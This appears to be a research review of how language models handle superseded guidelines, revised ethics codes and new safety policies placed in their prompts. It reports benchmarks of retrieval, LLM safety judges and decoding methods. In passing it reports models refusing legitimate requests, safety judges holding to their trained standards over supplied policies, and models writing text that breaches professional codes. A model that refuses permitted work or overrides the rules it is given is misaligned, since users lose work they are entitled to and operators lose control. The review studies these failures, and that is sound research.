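A single old statement in the prompt can still make a model's answers less accurate. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested two models on 74 questions about facts that a later statement had changed. Each prompt contained four statements, with instructions that later statements replaced earlier ones. In one condition, the prompt held the new statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

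Both models answered every question correctly without the old statement. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 of the new errors, the models gave the old value.

The facts were partly fictional. For example, one old statement said that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and the new one said that Thomas Kyd did. Both models answered Kyd when they saw only the new statement, although they had probably learned about Beaumarchais in training. Memory alone therefore caused no errors in this test. But because many of the old values were true, memory may still have led the models to favor the old statement once it was also in the prompt. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar subjects to separate the effect of memory from that of the prompt.

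ChronoEvo's prompts contain both the earlier recommendation and the new passage, only the earlier one, or neither. It doesn't test the new passage alone, which is what a well-filtered search would supply. If models retain old guidance mainly because it is in the prompt, a system with such a search would retain less of it than ChronoEvo's 5.9% suggests. The omissions would probably remain, since they don't depend on having the old text.

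### Accepting advice that was never current

Wu and colleagues (not the ClashEval team) tested whether models both endorse new advice and reject old advice. Their benchmark, DriftMedQA, starts from 195 recommendations in current guidelines on diabetes and infectious disease. For each, they wrote a contradictory "pseudo-outdated" version. They might change "adults under 60" to "adults under 70", or "may consider" to "should recommend".

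Qwen2.5-72B then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the other ten added a social or psychological factor, such as a patient's self-diagnosis. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half with current advice that the model should endorse and half with invented advice that it should reject.

GPT-4o endorsed current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the invented advice in only 39.5%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 92% and 27.8%. These figures partly reflect a tendency to agree, since a model that endorsed everything would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o did distinguish the two kinds of advice to some extent, because it endorsed the invented advice less often, about 60% of the time.

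Some models had the opposite tendency. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the invented advice, the most of the seven models. But its average over the two measures was no higher than about 60%, so it can't have endorsed much more than 40% of the current advice. A high rejection score alone doesn't show that a model can identify current advice.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

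conflict ratio = pairs with both versions endorsed / pairs with at least one version endorsed

The retrieval collection held only the 195 current recommendations, and the model received the two closest matches. The search found the right recommendation 92% of the time. Retrieval made every model tested with it more likely to endorse current advice. But it also made Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B less likely to reject the invented advice. Ministral-8B's conflict ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.40, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 0.45 to 0.70.

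Wu and colleagues suspect that the retrieved text interacts with the models' memory. A simpler explanation is that a weak model might treat a close match as confirmation, since the retrieved recommendation often differs from the invented one by a single word or number. Such a model would endorse more advice of both kinds, as these two models did.

The researchers also fine-tuned three small models with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer endorsed the current recommendation, and the rejected answer endorsed the invented one. Fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio only from 0.45 to 0.43. With retrieval added, it fell to 0.26, and Ministral-8B's fell to 0.10. All three models got their best overall scores when fine-tuning and retrieval were combined.

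These gains are weak evidence of how the models would handle the next revision. Wu and colleagues trained each model until it answered correctly for all 195 pairs, then tested it on scenarios about the same pairs. Fine-tuning helped the models apply memorized recommendations to new patients. A hospital would have to repeat the training whenever a guideline changed.

DriftMedQA also can't show that a model has learned an older guideline. The researchers invented the supposedly outdated versions, so a model that accepts one can't have learned it from a superseded guideline, unless the invention happens to match a real one. In the published version, Wu and colleagues renamed the benchmark ConflictMedQA, and their abstract more accurately calls the advice "incorrect" instead of outdated.

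### A test that separates the two sources

A better test would vary two possible sources of old guidance, the model's training and the prompt, while always giving the model the new text. Some revisions would be real ones for which the model gives the old recommendation when asked without any documents. Others would come from fictional guidelines about invented drugs and diseases, matched with the real ones for length and type of change. The model would see each revision with and without the old text. The retention rates in this table are invented.

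| Revision | Old text not in the prompt | Old text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 1% | 4% |
| Real, old version in memory | 3% | 10% |

The model has no source for the old rule in the top left cell, so its 1% is the background rate of error. Memory alone adds 2 points and the prompt alone adds 3. If the two effects added up, the bottom right cell would be 6% instead of 10%. The extra 4 points would mean that the model finds it harder to set aside an old text in the prompt when it has also learned the old rule.

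The researchers could also swap the dates on some real revisions, so that the old recommendation appeared as the update. If models adopted these false updates more completely than the true ones, the likely reason would be that they had learned the old recommendations in training.

DriftMedQA needs a smaller change. It could pair each current recommendation with two alternatives, one from a past guideline and one that is equally plausible but invented. If models accepted the past recommendation more often than the invented one, that would be evidence that they remembered it. Guan and colleagues used a similar comparison in their multiple-choice questions.

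### Withdrawing a warning and removing a rule

Models may be worse at dropping a rule than at adopting one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on paired questions about drug-safety rules. The questions in each pair differed in a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, that determined whether the rule applied. On average, models were right 57.7% of the time when the rule applied and 37.1% when it didn't.

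Of the 28 models, 25 scored higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 62.0% when it applied and 35.3% when it didn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was an exception, with 74.6% and 77.9%, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

One rule requires a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is under 30 mL/min. The patient in one question is 73 and has a clearance of 52 mL/min, so none of the listed drugs needs a lower dose. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the patient's clearance and correctly chose "None of the above", but then raised a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys and gave tramadol as its final answer.

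Models mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of the answers where they wrongly kept a warning. As in ChronoEvo, they could notice a change without acting on it. The answer format may explain part of the asymmetry. When the rule didn't apply, the correct choice was often "None of the above", which models may be reluctant to choose.

The tramadol example only partly resembles removing a rule from a professional code. The tramadol rule is still in force, but the patient doesn't meet its condition. When an association deletes a rule, the rule no longer applies to anyone, and a model can't tell this from the facts of the case. Hou and colleagues also supplied no rule text, so the models had to work from memory.

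It also matters whether a revision removes a permission or lifts a prohibition. The 2010 amendment to Standard 1.02 removed a permission, so a model biased toward caution would tend to reach the amended verdict anyway. The medication result is a closer match for a revision that lifts a prohibition, after which a model might keep warning psychologists about conduct that their association now allows.

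Models can also abandon an answer that is still correct after a revision. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After a model chose the candidate with priority, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again. The models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate had the highest score.

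When the models were allowed to reason briefly, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. Two sets of logic problems showed the same imbalance, but a task about tracking events showed the reverse. Instructions to review the remaining evidence improved results by about 3 points on average. Fine-tuning on the same type of task improved them by more than 30 points, but little of the gain from fine-tuning on the candidate task carried over to the other tasks.

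The medication study and the retraction study seem to conflict, but a difference between their tasks could explain this. Park and colleagues announced the withdrawal of a fact that the models had just read. In the medication questions, the models had to work out for themselves that a familiar warning no longer applied. ChronoEvo's removals are closer to the announced withdrawal, because the model could compare the old recommendation with a passage from the new guideline.

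A revision can also remove a rule without noting the change. The current text of Standard 1.02 doesn't mention that the permission to follow the law was removed. If a search returns only that text, nothing in it directly contradicts a model's memory of the permission. None of these studies tests that case.

The subpoena for therapy records would make a good test because a model could fail in two ways. It might keep applying the old permission, or it might treat its removal as a ban and tell the psychologist that she must refuse.

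## Reporting a new norm, judging by it and acting on it

Most of the evidence that models follow a retrieved text concerns simple facts. Whether they follow a retrieved norm may depend on what the user asks. A model with the amended Standard 1.02 in its prompt might quote it correctly but still excuse conduct that the new wording no longer excuses, or help a psychologist write a defense that it rules out.

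### Three tasks for one standard

Take the psychologist whose superior ordered her to advise interrogators on keeping a detainee awake, and suppose the order came in 2012. She objected and then obeyed. Three requests about her case test different things:

| Task | Request | Answer under the 2002 wording | Answer under the amended wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | What does Standard 1.02 say about conflicts with the law? | Psychologists may follow the law if other steps fail | They must take reasonable steps consistent with the code, and can't use the standard to justify violating human rights |
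| Judging | Does Standard 1.02 excuse her? | Yes | No |
| Acting | Draft her reply to the ethics committee, arguing that Standard 1.02 allowed her to obey | Write the reply | Decline to make that argument |

A model can report the standard just by reading it, but judging the case also requires applying it to the facts. The drafting request is harder because the user doesn't ask what the standard says. The model has to notice that the standard rules out the argument and then turn down part of what the user wants.

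Refusing to draft this reply would be weak evidence that a model had followed the code. Developers train models not to help with torture, so a model that had never seen Standard 1.02 might also refuse. A subpoena for therapy records makes a better test. Suppose a psychologist asks for a letter telling her client that Standard 1.02 lets her hand over the records because other steps have failed. The request looks harmless, but the amended standard no longer contains that permission. A model that writes the letter has not acted on the amended standard in its prompt, even if it can recite it.

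### New terms and new definitions of safety

The most detailed evidence on judging comes from tests of models that developers use to check requests to a chatbot. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these "judges": ten general models and three trained specifically for safety work. Each judge read a user's request and a safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

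The usual policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, sexual abuse of children, and violence and hate. For most of these subjects, neutral information counted as safe. The researchers divided the judge's work into understanding the request and applying the policy to it. They measured each part by changing one element of the prompt and counting how many verdicts changed:

context-sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(x + c, s) ≠ f(x, s) ]

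steerability = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(x, s′) ≠ f(x, s) ]

Here *f(x, s)* is the judge's verdict on request *x* under policy *s*, and *N* is the number of requests. The explanation *c* describes a term in the request, and *s′* is a different policy. The bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Context-sensitivity is adapted from Du and colleagues' susceptibility score.

Neither score shows whether a changed verdict is correct, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with human labels.

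The judges could learn new terms from notes. One test set had 194 English requests that mentioned words, meanings or events from after July 2024, close to many judges' training cutoffs. The accompanying notes defined "Bombakhalas", for example, as slang for something crazy that is about to finish. Adding the notes raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06, while irrelevant notes made little difference. The notes brought no consistent gain on a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most judges already knew the local terms. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words.

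The judges were much slower to adopt a new policy. Variant A classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Variant B classified any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. In the multilingual set, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

Removing the policy barely affected the judges' accuracy. They had apparently learned a similar standard in training, so their good scores under the usual policy didn't show that they were using it. A test of whether a model uses an ethics code would have the same problem if it covered only provisions that had never been revised.

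Most of the judges could follow a policy that had nothing to do with what they had learned about safety. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, they classified more than 95% of texts correctly. The researchers also applied this policy to the multilingual requests, many of which were harmful. None of the requests mentioned sports, so the judges should have classified them all as safe. Most did, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% wrong.

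### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

Alloula and colleagues then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2. Steerability more than doubled. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two classes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | Usual policy | Variant A, safety labels | Variant A, numbers | Variant B, safety labels | Variant B, numbers |
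|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with answers | 72.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 66.4 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with answers | 65.7 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

In SORRY-Bench, a public collection, the judge decides whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. Its two variants changed the rules for other subjects.

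For the multilingual requests, using numbers as labels restored all the accuracy the judges had lost under Variant A. But when the judges assessed the chatbot's answers under Variant B, number labels lowered their accuracy to chance. A judge can therefore change many verdicts without changing the right ones. The table also doesn't show that judges are generally unable to adopt new policies, because with safety labels their accuracy under Variant A rose slightly in two of the five rows.

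Besides using different labels, the version of the prompt with numbers spelled out which content belonged in which category for every subject, and that layout may have been easier to follow. The layout made little difference under the usual policy, though, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The judges also had to answer without explanation, and models that reason first may do better. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) measured how well models follow instructions that go against habits from training, such as writing code without comments. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English, compared with 40% for the ordinary version. Few of these instructions involve ethics, so part of models' resistance to unusual policies may be a general difficulty with breaking habits.

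### Judges that did follow the policy

In another experiment, LLM judges changed a large share of their verdicts when given a lenient policy instead of a strict one. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave the judges records of AI agents' actions and asked whether each agent had acted safely. The lenient policy covered the same risks as the strict one but used weaker language, such as "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation".

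| Judge | Verdicts that changed (of 200) | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

All but one of these changes went in the expected direction, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. Smaller edits had much less effect. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" changed at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond the variation from repeating the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the top of the policy, which shouldn't have changed any verdict, changed up to 9.1%.

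This could be a problem for amended codes, which often change only a few words. In the 2002 ethics code, the qualification about human rights was separate from Standard 1.02, and its position alone might affect a model's verdict. However, the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after such rearrangements than when given the same prompt twice.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on professional codes. The team generated requests from fifteen Russian-language codes, including those for psychologists, notaries, auditors and journalists. A model based on Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each answer conflicted with a particular clause. Alloula and colleagues had found that judges keep to their own standards, so the *TenetBench* team checked whether this one was using the clause at all.

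The researchers took 300 answers that the judge had found in violation of a clause and replaced that clause with one from another profession's code. The judge withdrew 91.3% of its violation verdicts. When the replacement was a different clause from the same code, the judge withdrew 68.7%. Some of the verdicts it kept in that case were probably correct, since the new clause did apply to the answer in nine of the 30 same-code pairs the researchers read.

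The swap shows that this judge can detect when a clause is irrelevant. An amended standard is a harder test, because it covers the same conduct as the old one but can lead to the opposite verdict. The researchers also tested only changes from violation to no violation, not the reverse.

### Why the results differ

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Alloula and colleagues knew which verdicts should change, and the judges made at most about a third of those changes. Weng and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed and in which direction. A judge that called every agent unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would score perfectly on direction without assessing the cases. Weng and colleagues also drew half of their main sample from cases where human annotators had reached different verdicts under strict and lenient standards. These cases make up only about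 10% of the original collection, so changed verdicts were probably more common in this test than in ordinary use.

The difference is probably due in part to the models having learned some standards more strongly than others. Developers work hard to teach models how to handle self-harm and sexual content. How much risk an agent may take is a matter of degree, and training may leave a model with no firm standard for it. Training may teach even less about a notary's procedures and nothing about banning ball sports. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies measured how strongly each judge had learned the standard that the new policy replaced.

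Whether the new rule is stricter or looser may matter too, though the evidence is thin. Some judges readily called ball sports unsafe but wouldn't call harmful requests safe, which suggests that they accept a stricter rule more easily than a looser one. Yet Variant B only tightened the rules, and the judges resisted it as well. Perhaps developers had trained them not to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Weng and colleagues compared the strict and lenient policies with each other, so their results don't show which policy was further from a judge's own standard.

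Of these explanations, researchers have directly varied only the wording of the task. Safety training has already given a model a meaning for "unsafe" but not for "category 1". The TenetBench judge had to decide whether an answer conflicted with a given clause, and that wording also directs attention to the text. But wording can't explain all the results, because Weng and colleagues' judges changed many verdicts even with safety labels.

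If these explanations are right, a model should use the supplied text more often when asked "Does Standard 1.02, as worded here, permit this?" than when asked "Was this ethical?". Models should readily give the amended verdict on the interrogation order, because it agrees with what they learn about torture. Their verdict on the subpoena is harder to predict, since general safety training probably doesn't strongly favor either answer.

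### Helping a user breach a professional code

TenetBench also measured how models act when someone asks for help with ordinary professional work. Each request that conflicted with the professional code was paired with a legitimate request set in the same situation. One kind of conflicting request asks for a client statement that combines items the code requires the professional to list separately. Specialists found nearly all of the conflicting requests plausible for the profession.

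The tested models saw only the request, not the code, so their answers reflect what they learned in training. The table gives percentages for seven of the 14 configurations, each tested on 279 conflicting requests and their twins.

| Model | Avoided the conflict | Conflict with a warning | Conflict without a warning | Refused the legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
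| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.9 | 13.6 | 24.7 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.5 | 1.4 | 63.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.2 | 20.1 | 53.4 | 0.7 |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24.0 | 7.2 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 3.6 | 81.0 | 0.0 |

Eleven of the 14 configurations produced conflicting text for more than 60% of the requests. The rate across all 14 was 67%, and most of the conflicting answers included no refusal or warning. The better models did well mainly because they declined more of the conflicting requests, and they rarely refused the legitimate counterparts.

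Models often warned the user about a conflict but still wrote the conflicting text, as in 400 of the 551 answers that gave a warning without refusing. Turning on reasoning made two of the three models tested worse at avoiding the conflict. Qwen3.6-27B avoided it in 71% of cases without reasoning and 53% with it, and its refusals fell by half. When it stopped refusing, it often warned the user and then wrote the text. Reasoning may make a model better at following whatever instructions it is given, which would also fit the results of *Inverse IFEval*.

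The exact rates are less certain than the differences between strong and weak models. The judge found a conflict in 17% of the answers to legitimate twins, and human annotators flagged such answers about as often, so the pairs didn't separate legitimate from illegitimate work perfectly. The judge also shares a base model with one of the highest-ranked entries. Anichkov and colleagues had a model from another family write the tasks, and the results ruled out an advantage of more than about seven points for models related to the task generator. The gaps between the Qwen3.6 models and the older Qwen3 models are much larger than seven points.

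These results suggest that a retrieval system could fail by never giving the model the relevant professional code, though they don't test whether a model follows a code in its prompt. A user who wants a client statement may not mention ethics, so a search based on the request could return accounting documents and miss the clause that prohibits the statement. A developer could avoid this by putting the profession's code in the prompt whenever one of its members uses the system.

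Anichkov and colleagues review other benchmarks built from professional codes, but none they describe gives a model both an old and a current edition of the same code. Standard 1.02 would suit such an experiment. Researchers could ask for the subpoena letter twice, once with each wording in the prompt. A model that wrote the same letter both times would be ignoring the text, while one that refused both times would probably be following a general habit of caution.

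### Professional and general ethics

The TenetBench models did best where a professional duty resembled an ordinary moral one. They avoided a conflict 61% of the time on clauses that protect confidential information, compared with 28% on all other clauses. The rate was 25% on clauses about conflicts of interest and 23% on clauses about required procedures. Anichkov and colleagues point out that confidentiality overlaps with privacy, which general safety training covers.

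Asscher and Musolesi argue that a model's conduct in professional work depends on the professional ethics it has learned, its general ethics, how the two relate, and the situation. When the two kinds of ethics conflict, the model's conduct reflects some balance between them. They propose locating that balance by giving the model a series of scenarios that differ only slightly.

Ethicists disagree about how professional ethics should relate to general ethics. A common view is that general ethics must take priority because a profession concerns only part of society. Others argue that professional duties should come from the same moral concerns as everyday life, with no gap between the two. Even if that is true, professional duties can include things an outsider would find odd, such as a lawyer taking one side in a dispute or a doctor asking intrusive questions.

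The 2010 amendment moved Standard 1.02 closer to general ethics, so a model could condemn the interrogation for reasons unrelated to the amendment. A stricter test would use a revision that moved a code away from general ethics, such as one that required psychologists to keep a secret that most people would expect them to reveal. If strong training makes new norms harder to adopt, models should have more trouble with a revision like that.

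### Norms in the weights and norms in the prompt

A theory of human behavior predicts that learned norms will usually prevail over new ones. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describe people as something like language models that act by working out what someone like them would do in the situation. They distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people follow without being able to state exactly.

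In one theory of norms, a new explicit norm works like text in a language model's prompt and affects behavior only when a person brings it to mind, while implicit norms work like the model's weights. Repetition can make an explicit norm implicit, after which argument has little effect on it. According to the theory, implicit norms usually prevail when the two conflict, much as training has been found to change a language model's behavior more reliably than instructions do.

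Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) had already applied these ideas to chatbots in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They point out that appropriate behavior differs between a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant. A professional code is one of many ways to specify what suits a role.

The theory's main rival is rational choice theory, in which people weigh the consequences of their options and pick the best one. On that view, a new rule can change behavior quickly if breaking it carries a penalty. Leibo and colleagues agree that incentives matter but think their model explains the same behavior more simply. A language model doesn't lose a license for ignoring a professional code, so rational choice theory explains less about how it responds to a norm that appears only in its prompt.

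The analogy with language models has a weak point. The theory describes implicit norms both as norms in the weights and as norms people can't put into words. A model that has learned the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 holds it in its weights but may also be able to recite it, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether such a norm would resist new text as firmly as a habit does.

### False claims about cultural norms

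In one experiment, a single sentence in the prompt was often enough to override what a model knew about customs, even though customs should be a good case for the theory because people mostly learn them by repetition. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 scenarios about customs in 75 countries and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host. The documented custom is to open the present later.

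When the prompt named only the country, the models' advice matched the documented custom in 58% to 75% of scenarios. When the prompt also stated the true custom, the match rate rose to between 93% and 96%. When it stated a false custom, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the rate fell to between 16% and 43%.

The percentage of answers that still matched the true custom varied greatly with the source that the prompt gave for the false claim. The table shows this percentage in a smaller sample for each way the prompt presented the claim.

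| Model | From a guide to local customs | No source | From hearsay | Followed by the user's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 18.0 | 30.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.5 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.0 | 48.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 |

The models still contained the correct information. Arif and colleagues took scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when it was given only the country. With the false claim added, Llama gave the right advice in 25.5% of them. When the researchers blocked the model from using the words of the claim, the figure rose to 88.9%.

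These results are evidence against a simple rule that norms learned in training override norms in the prompt. They also support the third premise for customs, since retrieved text usually comes with a source and the models readily followed a claim that came with a source. Customs about gifts probably get much less attention in safety training than self-harm does, which may be why a statement in the prompt was enough to sway the models here but a new safety policy often wasn't. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

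The study also found that, when the prompt named only the country, the models chose the right answer from two options more often than they gave the right advice in their own words (84% and 63% for Gemma). Adding the true custom to the prompt raised Gemma's scores to 98% and 93%. A model may therefore need the prompt to state a norm before applying it in open-ended advice, even if it can recognize the right answer without help.

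Naming the country made the models more likely to follow an unfamiliar norm. For countries outside the English-speaking group, the models followed a true custom that went against their usual advice in 61% to 67% of scenarios without the country's name and in 88% to 92% with it. Stating who issued a code and where it applies might help too, though nobody has shown this for professional ethics.

Arif and colleagues then trained the models to correct false claims about customs. Afterwards, 85% to 93% of answers matched the true custom despite a false claim, including for countries left out of the training. But when the prompt stated a true custom, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than in the original models, and 10 to 14 points lower than in models trained on the same customs without the false claims. The researchers add that the training made models less willing to follow a genuine request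 from a person in the scenario, but they don't say by how much.

For a model trained before 2010, the amended Standard 1.02 would contradict what it had learned, much as the false claim about Indonesian gifts does. Training a model to resist such contradictions could make it reject a real revision, unless it also learned to check who issued the new text and when. Each custom in this study had only one correct version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models could tell a revised norm from a false one.

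## Methods that make a model rely more on the retrieved text

The simplest method is to instruct the model to rely on the retrieved guideline. In the three-regimes study, all five models always followed the document when the prompt told them to use only that document. Although ChronoEvo's prompt to prioritize the updated evidence removed some outdated guidance, it did little to make answers complete.

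Other methods change a model's internal activity, its word probabilities or its weights. They need more access to the model than prompting does, and researchers have tested most of them on false passages about simple facts rather than on revised guidelines.

### Attention heads and stored facts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier words to the current one, so they can carry over an answer from a document. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes each word's information separately and seems to help recall facts.

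Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into word probabilities to see where the document's answer and the memorized one diverge. In every model family, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits earlier evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers process the subject of a fact and later layers form the answer. It is less clear where a model stores the fact. Augenstein reports that removing most of the feed-forward neurons her group studied did not change the predictions much, and she suspects that attention weights hold some of the knowledge.

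Earlier researchers had labeled some attention heads "context heads" and others "memory heads", and switched off one kind to favor the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles aren't fixed. They gave a small Gemma model false claims about capital cities, either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage. Then they ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the false answer after the single sentence. For two of the top four, the effect reversed with the passage. Switching off one of these two heads raised the probability by 13 points after the sentence and lowered it by 17 after the passage.

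The effects of switching off individual heads also did not add up when several were switched off together. After a coherent false passage, the model gave the true capital a probability of only 3%. Switching off the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%, although switching off any one of them alone increased the probability. Switching off an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

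Li and colleagues also analyzed a tiny transformer, the type of network behind these models, that learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject and copying a word from earlier in the text. They show that training can put both skills into the same head. When a prompt triggers both, the model recalls the fact if

e^(C₁) · C₃ < e^(C₂) · C₄

and copies from the text otherwise. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word in the text and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then outputs the copied word and the stored fact. Copying also depends on a head in the layer below. If someone removes that lower head, the upper one turns from copying to recalling, which is the kind of reversal seen in Gemma.

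To avoid these reversals, Li and colleagues select only heads with a consistent effect and run the model twice. The first run records the heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. On questions where a name in the passage had been swapped, the share of answers matching the passage rose from 24.5% to 49.5% for Llama 2 7B and from 18.5% to 35.3% for Llama 3 8B.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, leave individual heads alone. They compared a model's average internal state for questions asked alone with its average state for the same questions after a contradictory passage. The difference between the two averages is a direction *v*, and the software adds a multiple of it at one layer:

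h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the internal state at the end of the prompt. A positive α makes the model rely more on its memory, and a negative α makes it rely more on the document.

The researchers found the direction using simple false passages and then tried it on other tasks with four models. Accuracy rose by 5 to 20 points on a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, but by only 1 to 3 points on a test with ordinary retrieved pages, some stale or irrelevant. The gains were 0.4 to 4.3 points on two tests of following written rules, which are the closest of these tests to applying a professional norm.

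When nothing contradicted the models' memory, shifting them toward the document lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on questions they otherwise answered correctly. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial services don't normally provide.

### Context-aware decoding

A different method works on the probabilities of the next word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the document at every step and amplify the difference. They call this context-aware decoding:

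p̃(y) ∝ p(y | x, c)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

Here *y* is a possible next word, *x* the question and *c* the document. The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting *a* to 0 changes nothing, and larger values amplify the document's effect.

Suppose the answer depends on one word, which gives either the new norm or the old one. With *a* = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

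| Norm | Without the document | With the document | Before rescaling | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | 45% | 0.45^1.5 / 0.05^0.5 = 1.350 | 76% |
| Old | 95% | 55% | 0.55^1.5 / 0.95^0.5 = 0.418 | 24% |

The model would have preferred the old norm even after reading the document, but the adjustment reverses this.

The document had already raised the odds on the new norm from 5:95 to 45:55, a factor of about 15.5. Context-aware decoding multiplies the odds again by the square root of 15.5, or about 3.9, so it treats one document as if it were one and a half independent documents. This is rational only if the model gave the document too little weight the first time.

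The formula doesn't account for whether the retrieved document is correct. Suppose a model has learned the current norm, but the search returns the superseded guideline, which raises the old norm's probability from 5% to 45%. The model would still favor the current norm, at 55%, without the adjustment, but the adjustment raises the old norm's probability to 76%.

A document that is merely distracting can also make the model less accurate. Suppose it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 98% to 80% and raises that of a wrong one from 2% to 20%. With *a* = 1, the correct answer ends up at about 25%, because the formula favors answers whose probability rose, and the wrong answer's rose tenfold.

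*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which context-aware decoding turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both from memory and with the passage, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

The remedy compares the model's probabilities with and without the document at each step. If they are similar and the model is confident without the document, the software uses the answer from memory. Otherwise it usually uses the probabilities with the document unchanged, and it amplifies the difference for only 1% to 2% of word fragments. On questions chosen to separate helpful passages from unhelpful ones, this raised accuracy by 26 to 42 points over plain context-aware decoding. But in another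 sample of 100 questions paired with distracting passages, Llama 3.1 8B got 50 right without the passage, 29 with it, and only 31 with both the passage and the remedy.

Context-aware decoding produced large early gains partly because the models were weak. With *a* = 1, Shi and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on swapped-name passages from 9.6% to 37.7%. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested the method on six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table compares context-aware decoding with ordinary sampling and their own method, factorized contrastive decoding. The first two columns are average scores out of 100.

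| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage | Correct answers on ordinary passages that it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | – |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 7.1% |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.7% |

By these figures, context-aware decoding helps overall only if more than about a fifth of the passages contradict the model's memory. A hospital's share could easily be lower, since most recommendations don't change in any given year.

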